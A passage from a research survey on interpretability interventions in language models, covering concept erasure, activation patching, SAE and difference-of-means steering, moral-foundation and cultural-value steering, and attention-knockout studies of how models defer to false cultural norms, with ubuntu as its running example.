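completeness = 1 − *k*/(*k* − 1) × δ

where δ is the distance between the probe's actual probabilities and these equal ones. For a yes-or-no property, δ is just the difference in the probability of "yes". If the probe still gives ubuntu a probability of 0.7 after the erasure, δ is 0.2 and completeness is 0.6. When an intervention sets the property to a new value instead of erasing it, the goal is a probability of 1 for that value, and completeness is 1 − δ.

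Selectivity measures how little the intervention changes other properties. It equals 1 − δ/*m*, where δ is now the change in the probe's probabilities for another property and *m* is the largest change possible. If the probability of care falls from 0.9 to 0.8, *m* is 0.9 and selectivity is about 0.89. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is about 0.72 in this example.

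Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb hidden. The target property was the number (singular or plural) of the subject ("boy"), and the other property was the number of the noun nearer the verb ("keys"). The table shows results for four of the methods in the final layer, each at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
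|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation to the other side of INLP's boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Alters the activation until a nonlinear probe changes its answer | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erases one linear direction after another | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases the smallest subspace that defeats a linear probe | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers, so their results differ because AlterRep replaces the value and INLP erases it. No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear replacements did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in the last three.

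Erasure scores low on completeness partly because of how Canby and colleagues measure it. If a probe gives every sentence a 90% chance of having a singular subject after an erasure, it can no longer distinguish singular from plural, but completeness is only 0.2 because the probabilities are far from equal. Canby and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes were not trained on erased activations, and that no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The comparison still favours replacement in practice, since more reliable interventions generally changed BERT's answers more. In a study of ubuntu, replacement would mean moving a story's activation to where the activations of stories without ubuntu normally lie.

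Linear erasure also leaves nonlinear traces of the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains a network to compress an activation into a form independent of the concept, then rebuild the activation from that form and a chosen value of the concept. Choosing a different value steers the model. The paper proves that this changes only the concept if reconstruction and independence are both perfect and a further mild condition holds. A network trained on a few hundred ubuntu stories would be unlikely to meet those conditions.

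### Activations that no text produces

Changing one part of an activation can create a combination of values that never occurs when the model reads text. In an example based on one from Grant and colleagues, all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1. One story has the activation (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Copying the first number of the first story's activation into the second's gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues found abnormal activations after three common interventions on real models: patching with average differences, reconstruction with an SAE, and a version of DAS.

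The abnormality is harmless if it does not affect later layers. If *W* holds the weights of the next step and *Wv* = 0, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*, so adding *v* does not change that step's output. But an abnormal activation can also trigger computation that never happens on ordinary text. The model may then give the expected answer through a mechanism it does not normally use.

Researchers usually cannot tell which pathway in a model produced an answer, so in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways of their own to four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention produced unusual activity in later layers. Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million interventions and could switch the added pathways off to see which successes depended on them.

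Measuring how far the changed activation was from normal ones did not help identify the successes that depended on a planted pathway. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", two standard distance measures had an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46. The successes that depended on the planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine successes were.

Liu and Chen used a better test. They forced each neuron in later layers to stay within its range from normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This identified the false successes with an AUROC of at least 0.82 when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range but the combination of activations was abnormal.

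DAS was especially prone to using the planted pathways. When a DAS search was trained with the pathways present and individual neurons could reveal them, the pathways supplied more than half of the decision in 81–100% of the search's successes on the "he" or "she" task.

Experiments with planted pathways show what can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of intervention successes depended on individual neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that normally carry the information.

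### Dormant pathways

Even without a planted route, copying along one direction can create an effect from two parts of an activation that have nothing to do with each other. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

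Only the third number carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero, though changing it could affect the output.

A base input of 1 gives the hidden numbers (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Copying the third number from the source to the base changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Copying the score along (0.71, 0.71, 0) has the same effect, even though that direction leaves out the third number. The patched numbers are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the first number differs between the inputs, so copying the score also changes the second number, which affects the output.

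Makelov and colleagues found what they regard as the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences that name two people and then describe one giving something to the other. If John hands Mary some milk, for example, the missing last word is "Mary". They patched between sentences that differed in the order of the names, to try to make the model favour "John". On their scale, 0% means no effect and 100% means the average preference for "Mary" disappears.

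| What they copied | Whole component | Learned direction | Same direction without the part that the next weights ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MLP's neuron values | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Copying all of the MLP's neuron values had no useful effect, but one direction within them seemed to encode the order of the names. Removing the part of that direction that has no influence on the output eliminated most of its effect. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect under the same test, and Makelov and colleagues treat it as a genuine representation of name order. They recommend patching the residual stream because it is less prone to this illusion.

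In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and see the result as a fact about how information spreads over many neurons. They also argue that the test in the last column would reject a sound direction. In the toy network, the third number is the right one to copy. Removing the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along this vector gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5.

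That calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues copy along the line that the vector spans, which means rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network rescaling removes it. This result gives little support to Makelov and colleagues' case, because their illusory direction also gives 5 when rescaled. The test cannot distinguish the two directions because the toy network has only one output.

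Wu and colleagues' other main objection is stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components often share a task, so one that accounts for nearly half of a preference matters even if it cannot reverse the answer alone. An ubuntu study should report both the shift in log odds and how often the model's choice changes, because a direction might cause the first without the second.

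Interventions on the residual stream can also mislead. In the table, copying its learned direction has a larger effect than copying the whole activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. If a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the opposite way. If the whole activation moves the log odds by 1.4 and one direction moves them by 3, the rest must move them by about −1.6.

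Standard DAS training rewards larger effects, so it tends to select such directions. On movie reviews, a DAS direction in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B had three times the effect of replacing the entire review. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the excess mostly disappeared in the last state before the output across 14 models. A larger DAS effect is therefore not better evidence for a concept, and the researcher should always copy the whole activation at the same place for comparison. In the worked test, copying the ubuntu direction closed 60% of the gap and copying the whole activation closed 70%, so the direction shows no such excess.

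### When a feature's label does not match its effect

An SAE feature's label can be a poor guide to what steering along that feature will do. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer". It was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered the model at several strengths while asking it questions such as whether it was sentient, and collected 96 answers at each strength.

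| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

If the label is accurate, strengthening the feature should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. Instead, at +500, the model often described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Most of these answers were repetitive, though the usual checks for broken text flagged none of them. Only 12 of the 96 met the study's standard for intact text, compared with 89 without steering.

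A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Suppressing it raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, and 89% of the text was intact. Disclaimers also fell from 97% to 61%, which fits the feature's label, but the switch to "we" was unexpected. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch like this. The study shows a label can miss part of a feature's effect, but gives little reason to think such switches are common.

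A feature labelled "ubuntu" would need the same tests. Researchers would steer with it at several strengths, check that the text stays intact, and compare the results with those from matched random directions. This would show whether steering brings out advice about belonging or a style of writing, such as proverbs.

Researchers also disagree about how well SAE steering works. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, a language model rated steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. AxBench reported that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs and that prompting worked much better than SAE steering or LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights.

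Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that poor labels were partly to blame. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a steering strength for each feature. With labels from several of the sites, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still worse than prompting.

The comparison is uneven because AxBench's developers had to steer towards the concepts they were given, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, and only tags with at least 50 posts. Prompting also did better on their concepts, which suggests that these were easier. A researcher studying ubuntu starts with a given concept, as AxBench's developers did, and the SAE may have no good feature for it.

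### Why steering success is not enough

A model can respond to steering along a direction that it never uses on its own. An extra term in the earlier toy model, where *x*₁ (care) and *x*₂ (ubuntu) are each 0 or 1 in ordinary stories, shows how:

praise = 2*x*₁ + 1 + 3 ReLU(*x*₂ − 1)

The last term is always zero for ordinary stories, so erasing *x*₂ or copying it from another story changes nothing. But adding 2 to *x*₂ raises the praise by 3 or 6. The researcher would have found what Joshi and colleagues call a "control handle", a way to control the model, even though ubuntu does not influence its normal verdicts.

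Steering may also change a model's words more than its judgements. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the final step from activations to words is roughly linear, so a steering direction raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others. A direction for ubuntu might only make "together" and "community" more likely, and a language model that rates the results could then be rating the vocabulary rather than the concept. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) steered a small Gemma 3 model towards "evil", and the judge at first gave credit for loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad". Forced choices between "A" and "B" avoid this problem because neither letter is related to community.

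A failure to steer is not good evidence that a concept is absent either. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found five kinds of factual concept in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering there had no effect because their directions did not line up with the output. The effect of steering also depends on which direction is chosen. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), the direction that was easiest to decode reduced a model's tool use much less than a simple difference of means did. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that probes pick up predictive directions that have little influence on later layers, and that excluding those directions made steering work better.

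To test whether a model uses ubuntu unprompted, researchers should present the burial dilemma without using the word "ubuntu", asking for an African perspective or adding a steering vector. If erasing or replacing the ubuntu score then changes the model's advice, and control interventions do not, the model was already using information along the ubuntu direction.

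## What interventions on moral and cultural representations have found

Researchers have intervened on moral categories broader than ubuntu, on differences in values between countries, and on how models use statements about local customs. Interventions of the last kind can help show whether a model lacks a piece of cultural knowledge or has it but does not act on it.

### Steering along the moral foundations

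In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues steered seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. To build a steering direction for each moral foundation, they started with short vignettes written by psychologists and used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to expand them to more than 200 per foundation. In one care vignette, a girl smirks at a stranger who has dropped a phone. Another set of vignettes describes people who break a social convention without doing anything immoral. The direction for a foundation is the difference between the model's mean activations on that foundation's vignettes and on the convention vignettes.

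Yu and colleagues first tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They measured how far the scores of, say, the care posts lay from those of a non-moral comparison group:

distance = *W*₁ / σ

Here *W*₁ is the average amount by which one group's scores would have to shift to match the other's, and σ is the typical spread within a group. In the base models, the distances ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, and every AUROC was above 0.55. If the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, a distance of 0.71 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate, with a median AUROC of 0.61, and loyalty was the hardest, with 0.56.

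The directions therefore carry over only weakly from vignettes to ordinary writing. These figures are also best cases, since each comes from the layer with the largest separation in the expected direction. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, about a third of the layers gave the opposite sign. The loyalty vignettes were also longer than the convention vignettes, averaging 14.7 words against 11.9, with little variation around either average. By a rough calculation, word count alone would separate the two sets with an AUROC of about 0.88, so the loyalty direction may partly encode length.

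Later training changed the distances differently in each model. The distance for care rose by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B and the distance for sanctity rose by 0.25 in Mistral 7B, while all five distances fell in Qwen2.5 7B, by 0.09 to 0.34. Yu and colleagues conclude that this training selectively rewires a structure that the base models already have. The rises are better evidence than the falls, because they compared each pair of models at the layer where the base model did best, which favours the base model.

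Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in all 14 models, with distances of only 0.06 to 0.27, and were also the closest pair at the layer of OLMo-2 1B described earlier. Methods that barely separate these two established foundations may not separate ubuntu from loyalty.

To test whether the directions affect answers, Yu and colleagues steered each model while it filled in the newer moral foundations questionnaire. They used seven steering strengths, from −20% to +20% of the typical length of an activation. A model passed for a foundation if, at some layer, a straight line with a positive slope relating steering strength to that foundation's score explained at least 90% of the variation in the score. Models passed in 68 of 70 cases.

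Even a random direction could meet this criterion. A small enough push in any direction changes the output almost linearly, and a random direction would have a positive slope about half the time. Yu and colleagues could also choose among all of a model's layers, which makes the criterion easier to meet. They do not report steering with random directions for comparison.

The size of the effect is more informative, and it varied widely. In the instruction-trained Mistral 7B, the slope was 2.62, so the strongest steering raised the rating by about half a point on a five-point scale. In the base version, the slope was 0.13, a rise of less than 0.03 points.

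Yu and colleagues also report only the score for the foundation they were steering, so a care direction that raised all five foundation scores equally would have counted as a success.

In 17 of 20 comparisons, steering with the ten SAE features most similar to a direction had a larger effect than steering with the full direction. As with DAS, a larger effect is not in itself better evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with these features also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by up to 3.5 percentage points, while steering with the full directions at the same strengths lowered it by no more than 2.3 points in any tested model.

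### Shared vocabulary and transfer to other questions

The vignettes and the questionnaire come from the same theory and cover the same subjects, so a direction could raise the care score just by making the model respond more strongly to words about suffering. It could also raise the score by making the model choose higher numbers, because each score is an average of ratings.

Yu and colleagues' transfer tests partly address this objection. They steered models along the direction from authority to care while the models answered a questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The steering should make the models value universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and benevolence more, and tradition and conformity less. They subtracted each model's average rating from its questionnaire ratings to remove any general preference for high numbers. They also asked the models to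 place their political views on a seven-point scale, where the steering should produce more liberal answers.

The six Schwartz scores, each measured in 14 models, moved as predicted in 76% of the 84 cases. The cases are not independent, because two of the six scores combine others and the scores tended to succeed or fail together. All six moved as predicted in eight models, and none did in the base version of Mistral 7B. Each score moved as predicted in 10 or 11 of the 14 models. If the direction were decided by coin toss, a score would move as predicted in at least 11 models about 3% of the time and in at least 10 about 9% of the time.

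The political question is the better test of the worry about vocabulary, because it shares almost no words with the vignettes. The answers moved as predicted in only four models, moved the other way in six, and hardly changed in four. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the noise in a single question and to training that discourages models from stating political views, and they may be right. The Schwartz results make it less likely that the steering depended on the exact wording of one questionnaire. But benevolence and conformity are close in meaning to care and respect for authority, so the steering may still depend on a wider vocabulary of kindness and obedience.

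A suitable comparison direction would make the evidence stronger. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) steered models with directions computed from histories of moral conduct and compared them with directions from favourable but morally irrelevant histories. It concluded that the effect was mostly specific to the moral content. On 200 items from another dataset, the moral direction had the larger effect in four models, whether the researchers added or subtracted it. For ubuntu, a care direction of the same length would be the natural comparison.

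Even a specific effect may not reflect how the model normally works. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) therefore compares a successful steering vector with the activation the model itself computes when it gives the target answer.

### Steering that moves several values at once

Some studies measured the effects on other values. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave six open models a Norwegian version of the older moral foundations questionnaire and compared the results with those of 1,282 Norwegians.

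Only three of the models passed the questionnaire's attention checks, two items with obvious answers. Both Norwegian-specialised models failed. The failing models' average scores looked close to human ones, but only because their answers were nearly flat. Qwen3-8B, one of the three that passed, did so 99% of the time on the normal scale but about 30% of the time when the scale was reversed, so it was probably responding to the position of the numbers.

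Andersen and Dichas first steered the models with a prompt to answer as an adult Norwegian who lives in a Nordic welfare society and has a moderate moral outlook typical of the country. In the three models that had passed, the prompt reduced the squared distance from the Norwegian average by 44% to 77%. The distance measure gives less weight to dimensions on which Norwegians themselves vary a lot.

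They then steered the model at layer 15 with the difference between its activations for one sentence about loyalty and one about betrayal. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma 4 E4B, on a scale from 6 to 36.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
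| Towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 |

Steering towards loyalty raised authority and purity at least as much as it raised loyalty. Steering towards betrayal should have lowered loyalty but also raised it slightly. In the two Qwen3 models, the five scores became almost identical.

Steering towards betrayal also reduced Gemma's squared distance from the Norwegian average from 5.42 to 1.87, about as low as the prompt brought it, mainly by lowering the model's care and fairness scores. A researcher who looked only at the distance might conclude that the steering had made the model more Norwegian.

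This was a weak version of activation steering. Andersen and Dichas used one pair of sentences and one layer, and they chose the steering strength using a model that failed the attention checks. Even directions built from eight stories per side are unstable, so a single pair was unlikely to isolate loyalty. The success of the prompt is also uncertain because they had no second Norwegian sample to test it on.

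Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, steered three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters along the two main axes of the World Values Survey, which run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values. They wrote 600 dilemmas with a language model's help and used half of them to build the steering directions. Steering a model along one axis also moved it along the other.

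Prompting produced the same coupling, which resembled the correlation between the axes in human survey data. Loyalty and authority scores were also correlated (0.67) in Andersen and Dichas's Norwegian sample. A model may therefore link two values because people do. If people who value ubuntu also tend to value care, steering a model towards ubuntu could raise both even if the model encodes them separately. Researchers can test for this using dilemmas in which ubuntu and care call for different acts, but not using averages over a whole questionnaire.

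### False statements about a culture's norms

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) intervened on how a model handles false claims about a culture. Its benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. A language model wrote them from the Cultural Atlas, a set of country profiles of common social norms. For example, according to the profile for Sweden, declining a second helping of food is not impolite, so the false norm for that scenario would be that it is impolite.

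Arif and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B for advice on each scenario. Two other language models judged whether the advice matched the documented norm, and their judgments agreed with human judgments about 86% of the time. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched.

| The prompt includes | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the situation | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
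| The country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| The country and the true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| The country and a false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

Adding a false norm to the country lowered the share of matching answers by 32 to 47 percentage points. All three models did worse than they did without any information about the country. For example, Llama originally answered that declining a second helping in Sweden is polite, but after the false norm was added, it presented the opposite as the Swedish custom.

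By default, the models followed the norms of English-speaking countries. When the prompt did not name a country, answers matched the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than the norms of the other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to 7 to 9 points. Naming the United States also changed the models' activations less than naming any other country did.

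The models recognised norms more often than they followed them. Given the country and two options, they chose the right one 76% to 87% of the time, but their open advice matched the norm 58% to 75% of the time. A forced-choice test of ubuntu, with options "A" and "B", avoids the vocabulary problem but could overstate how often the concept affects ordinary advice, so researchers should test open advice as well.

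### Predicting whether a model will resist

Arif and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a model would resist a false norm, meaning its advice would still match the documented norm. The probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their AUROCs were 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.92 for Qwen, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 for word counts. Arif and colleagues ranked the scores within each country, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting countries for which resistance was common.

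The probes' label is the model's own later behaviour, so a high AUROC here does not mean that the activations encode the true norm. The probes did about equally well on scenarios that the model got wrong even without a false norm, where it may have had no relevant knowledge. Most of the signal came from the false norm itself. The AUROCs were still 0.75 to 0.84 when the country was left out of the prompt.

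To see whether a model registers a conflict between the norm and the country, Arif and colleagues recorded its activation *h* in four versions of the prompt and computed

*I* = *h*(country and norm) − *h*(country) − *h*(norm) + *h*(neither)

*I* would be zero if the country and the norm each shifted the activation by a fixed amount, whether or not the other was present, so a nonzero *I* means that the effect of one depends on the other. The average difference in *I* between false and true norms served as a direction, which required no information about the model's answers. Scores along this direction predicted resistance with an AUROC of 0.73 in Qwen but only 0.58 in Llama and Gemma. Those two models did process true and false norms differently on average, but this difference had little connection with their answers.

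The same formula could be used for ubuntu. It would show whether a statement such as "sending money is enough" affects the activations differently when the story is set in KwaZulu-Natal than when it is set in Ohio.

### Blocking the false norm

A probe cannot show why a model accepts a false norm in its prompt. Arif and colleagues therefore used attention knockout, which stops some positions in the text from receiving information from others. At each position, an attention head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, and these weights add up to 1. In an invented example, a head gives 0.2 to the country, 0.5 to the false norm and 0.3 to everything else. Knockout sets the norm's weight to zero and rescales the other two to 0.4 and 0.6. The false norm is still in the prompt, but the positions where the model produces its answer no longer receive information from it.

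Arif and colleagues applied this to 400 scenarios in Llama and Gemma. They split the scenarios by whether the model had given a matching answer when told only the country, which they treat as a sign that it knew the norm. The table shows the percentage of matching answers when the prompt contains the false norm.

| Scenarios | Intervention | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm known | None | 25.5 | 17.6 |
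| Norm known | Blocked in a few middle layers | 66.0 | 73.2 |
| Norm known | Blocked in all layers | 88.9 | 85.7 |
| Norm not known | None | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Norm not known | Blocked in all layers | 13.9 | 25.8 |

Blocking the false norm restored most of the models' earlier correct answers and added few new ones. Arif and colleagues conclude that the false norm had overridden the models' knowledge without removing it. A wrong answer alone could not have shown this, because a model that lacks information about Swedish table manners may give the same advice as one that followed the prompt.

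Part of this result was almost bound to happen, because blocking a sentence in every layer is close to deleting it from the prompt, and Arif and colleagues had defined the known scenarios as those the model got right without that sentence. Across all 400 scenarios, Llama gave 58.0% matching answers with the norm blocked and 58.8% with no norm in the prompt, while Gemma gave 66.5% and 68.0%. The close match shows that the intervention disrupts little beyond the model's access to the norm.

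The model may work out the Swedish custom only when the prompt does not already answer the question, so this result does not show that the right answer was present in the activations while the model was giving the wrong one. To check, a researcher could train a probe to detect the true norm and apply it to runs in which the model follows the false one.

Blocking the norm only in layers 12 to 15 of Llama produced 73% of the full effect on resistance, and blocking it only in layers 18 to 23 of Gemma produced 86%. Blocking it in a later group of the same size had almost no effect in either model. In Llama, eight of the 128 attention heads in layers 12 to 15 accounted for nearly all of that group's effect, while in Gemma the best eight heads in layers 18 to 23 accounted for only about a fifth.

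Most layers of Qwen do not use ordinary attention, so Arif and colleagues tested it differently, by replacing the activations at the norm's positions with the average activation for the description of the situation. When they did this before the middle layers, matching answers on known scenarios rose from 53.3% to 93.4%. In all three models, true and false norms entered the computation at about the same depth, which suggests the models take in a stated norm in the same way whether or not it is true.

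### A feature that predicts better than it controls

Arif and colleagues also looked for SAE features that predict whether a model will resist a false norm. No single feature predicted this well in Llama or Gemma, where the highest AUROCs were 0.62 and 0.66, respectively. In Qwen, one feature reached 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 34 onwards. At layer 34, it was active for 89% of the answers that resisted a false norm and 37% of those that did not.

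They then switched the feature on or off while Qwen wrote 200 answers:

| Intervention | Answers that resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 46.2% |
| Feature off | 46.2% |
| Feature on | 49.5% |
| Feature on, at three times the strength | 49.5% |
| Random feature on | 46.0% |

Switching the feature on raised resistance by 3.5 percentage points more than switching on a random feature (95% interval 0 to 7). The interventions changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers, so they were strong enough to have some effect. Arif and colleagues suggest that many directions carry the response by this depth, and that the feature only reflects it. Other features might also compensate when this one is off, but the experiment shows that a feature can predict a response well without being a good way to control it.

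The feature tracks whether the model is about to depart from what the prompt states, so the obvious label, "false norm detector", would also have been wrong. It was active for 65% of the answers that departed from a true norm, compared with 17% of those that followed one. Similarly, a feature that is active whenever a model recommends visiting a sick neighbour might track disagreement with the user instead of ubuntu.

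### What makes a model defer

The way the prompt presented the false norm mattered a great deal. Arif and colleagues tested this on a sample of scenarios by changing only the text around the norm.

| Presentation of the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to a guide to local customs | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Stated without a source | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| Introduced as something the user had heard | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
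| Followed by the user's doubt | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

The figures are the percentages of answers that still matched the documented norm. Qwen's advantage disappeared when the norm had a reputable source. Naming the country didn't help either. Across the full benchmark, Llama resisted 28.4% of false norms when the country wasn't named and 17.9% when it was, perhaps because naming it made the claim more believable.

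Fine-tuning had similar results. Training the models on good answers to prompts that named only the country improved their advice for such prompts by 4.5 to 11.8 points in the countries used for training, but it also reduced their resistance to false norms to between 4% and 15%. When the training included false norms and answers correcting them, resistance rose to 85–92%, and it was just as high for eight countries left out of training.

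This second kind of training changed how the models handled claims but did little to improve their knowledge. When the prompt named only the country, no model gave more than 79% matching answers after either kind of training. The second kind also made answers to prompts with a true norm 5 to 7 points worse than before any fine-tuning, and made the models less willing to follow a genuine request from a person in the scenario. A model trained this way might also dismiss someone who correctly describes their own community's customs.

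### From norms to ubuntu

A researcher could adapt the method to the case of the sick neighbour. One prompt would place the two men in KwaZulu-Natal and ask what the healthy one should do. A second would add that people there consider it enough to send money. Suppose the model recommends a visit only for the first prompt. If blocking the added sentence makes the model recommend a visit again, it had the relevant information and the added sentence overrode it. If the model doesn't recommend a visit even for the first prompt, the knockout has no recommendation to restore, and the model may either lack the information or fail to use it.

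The result would still concern a norm, not a concept. A model might have learned that people in the area visit the sick without connecting this to burials, shared work or reconciliation. The researcher would need to repeat the test for each of these and show that the same representation affects the answers every time.

The added sentence is also not clearly false. CultureLens takes its norms from a single source and treats them as the right answers. But on the welfare reading of ubuntu, sending enough money might meet the main obligation, so a model that agreed would not necessarily have been misled.

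CultureLens also treats countries as cultures. It includes South Africa and Zimbabwe, but it cannot show whether a model distinguishes Zulu customs from those of other South Africans. All its prompts are in English, and a model might handle the same norm differently in Zulu. The three models have 8 to 27 billion parameters, and Arif and colleagues acknowledge that larger or proprietary models may resist false norms more often.

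### Interventions on a single named value

Searches of recent preprints for ubuntu, filial piety, face, honour and Confucian values found no study that intervened on a single moral concept from a minority culture. The searches were not exhaustive, and such a study might use other terms for the concept.

The closest case is *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which built a separate steering direction for each of 12 Chinese social values, such as harmony, patriotism and integrity. A language model wrote dilemmas based on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*, each with one option that upholds the value and one that conflicts with it. After graduate students reviewed the dilemmas, 14,400 remained, and the researchers had them translated from Chinese into five other languages.

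For each value, the direction is again a difference of means, this time between options that uphold the value and options that conflict with it. Xu and colleagues added the direction in the layers where the two means were furthest apart. Across four open models and four languages, this raised agreement with the favoured options by an average of 5.9 points. The largest gain was for Mistral 7B in Chinese, from 63.6 to 83.4, while most of the other scores started above 80. Directions computed from Chinese text also improved results in the other five languages.

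These results show that researchers can steer a model towards the acts a named value recommends, but not that the direction they use is specific to that value. In each dilemma, the conflicting option puts short-term or personal gain first, so a direction for harmony could represent a general preference for unselfish acts. That would also explain why it works in several languages. Several of the values, such as freedom and justice, also have ready English equivalents. Metz uses the word harmony for the core of ubuntu, but Xu and colleagues classify harmony as a national value alongside prosperity and democracy, so the two concepts may share little beyond the name.

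A stricter test would use the same dilemmas to check whether the harmony direction changes answers to the harmony dilemmas much more than answers to those about friendliness or justice. If it did, the direction would be capturing something particular to harmony. An ubuntu study would need the same comparison with care, loyalty and solidarity. Each dilemma would also need an alternative that is generous in its own way, such as paying all of a neighbour's medical bills.
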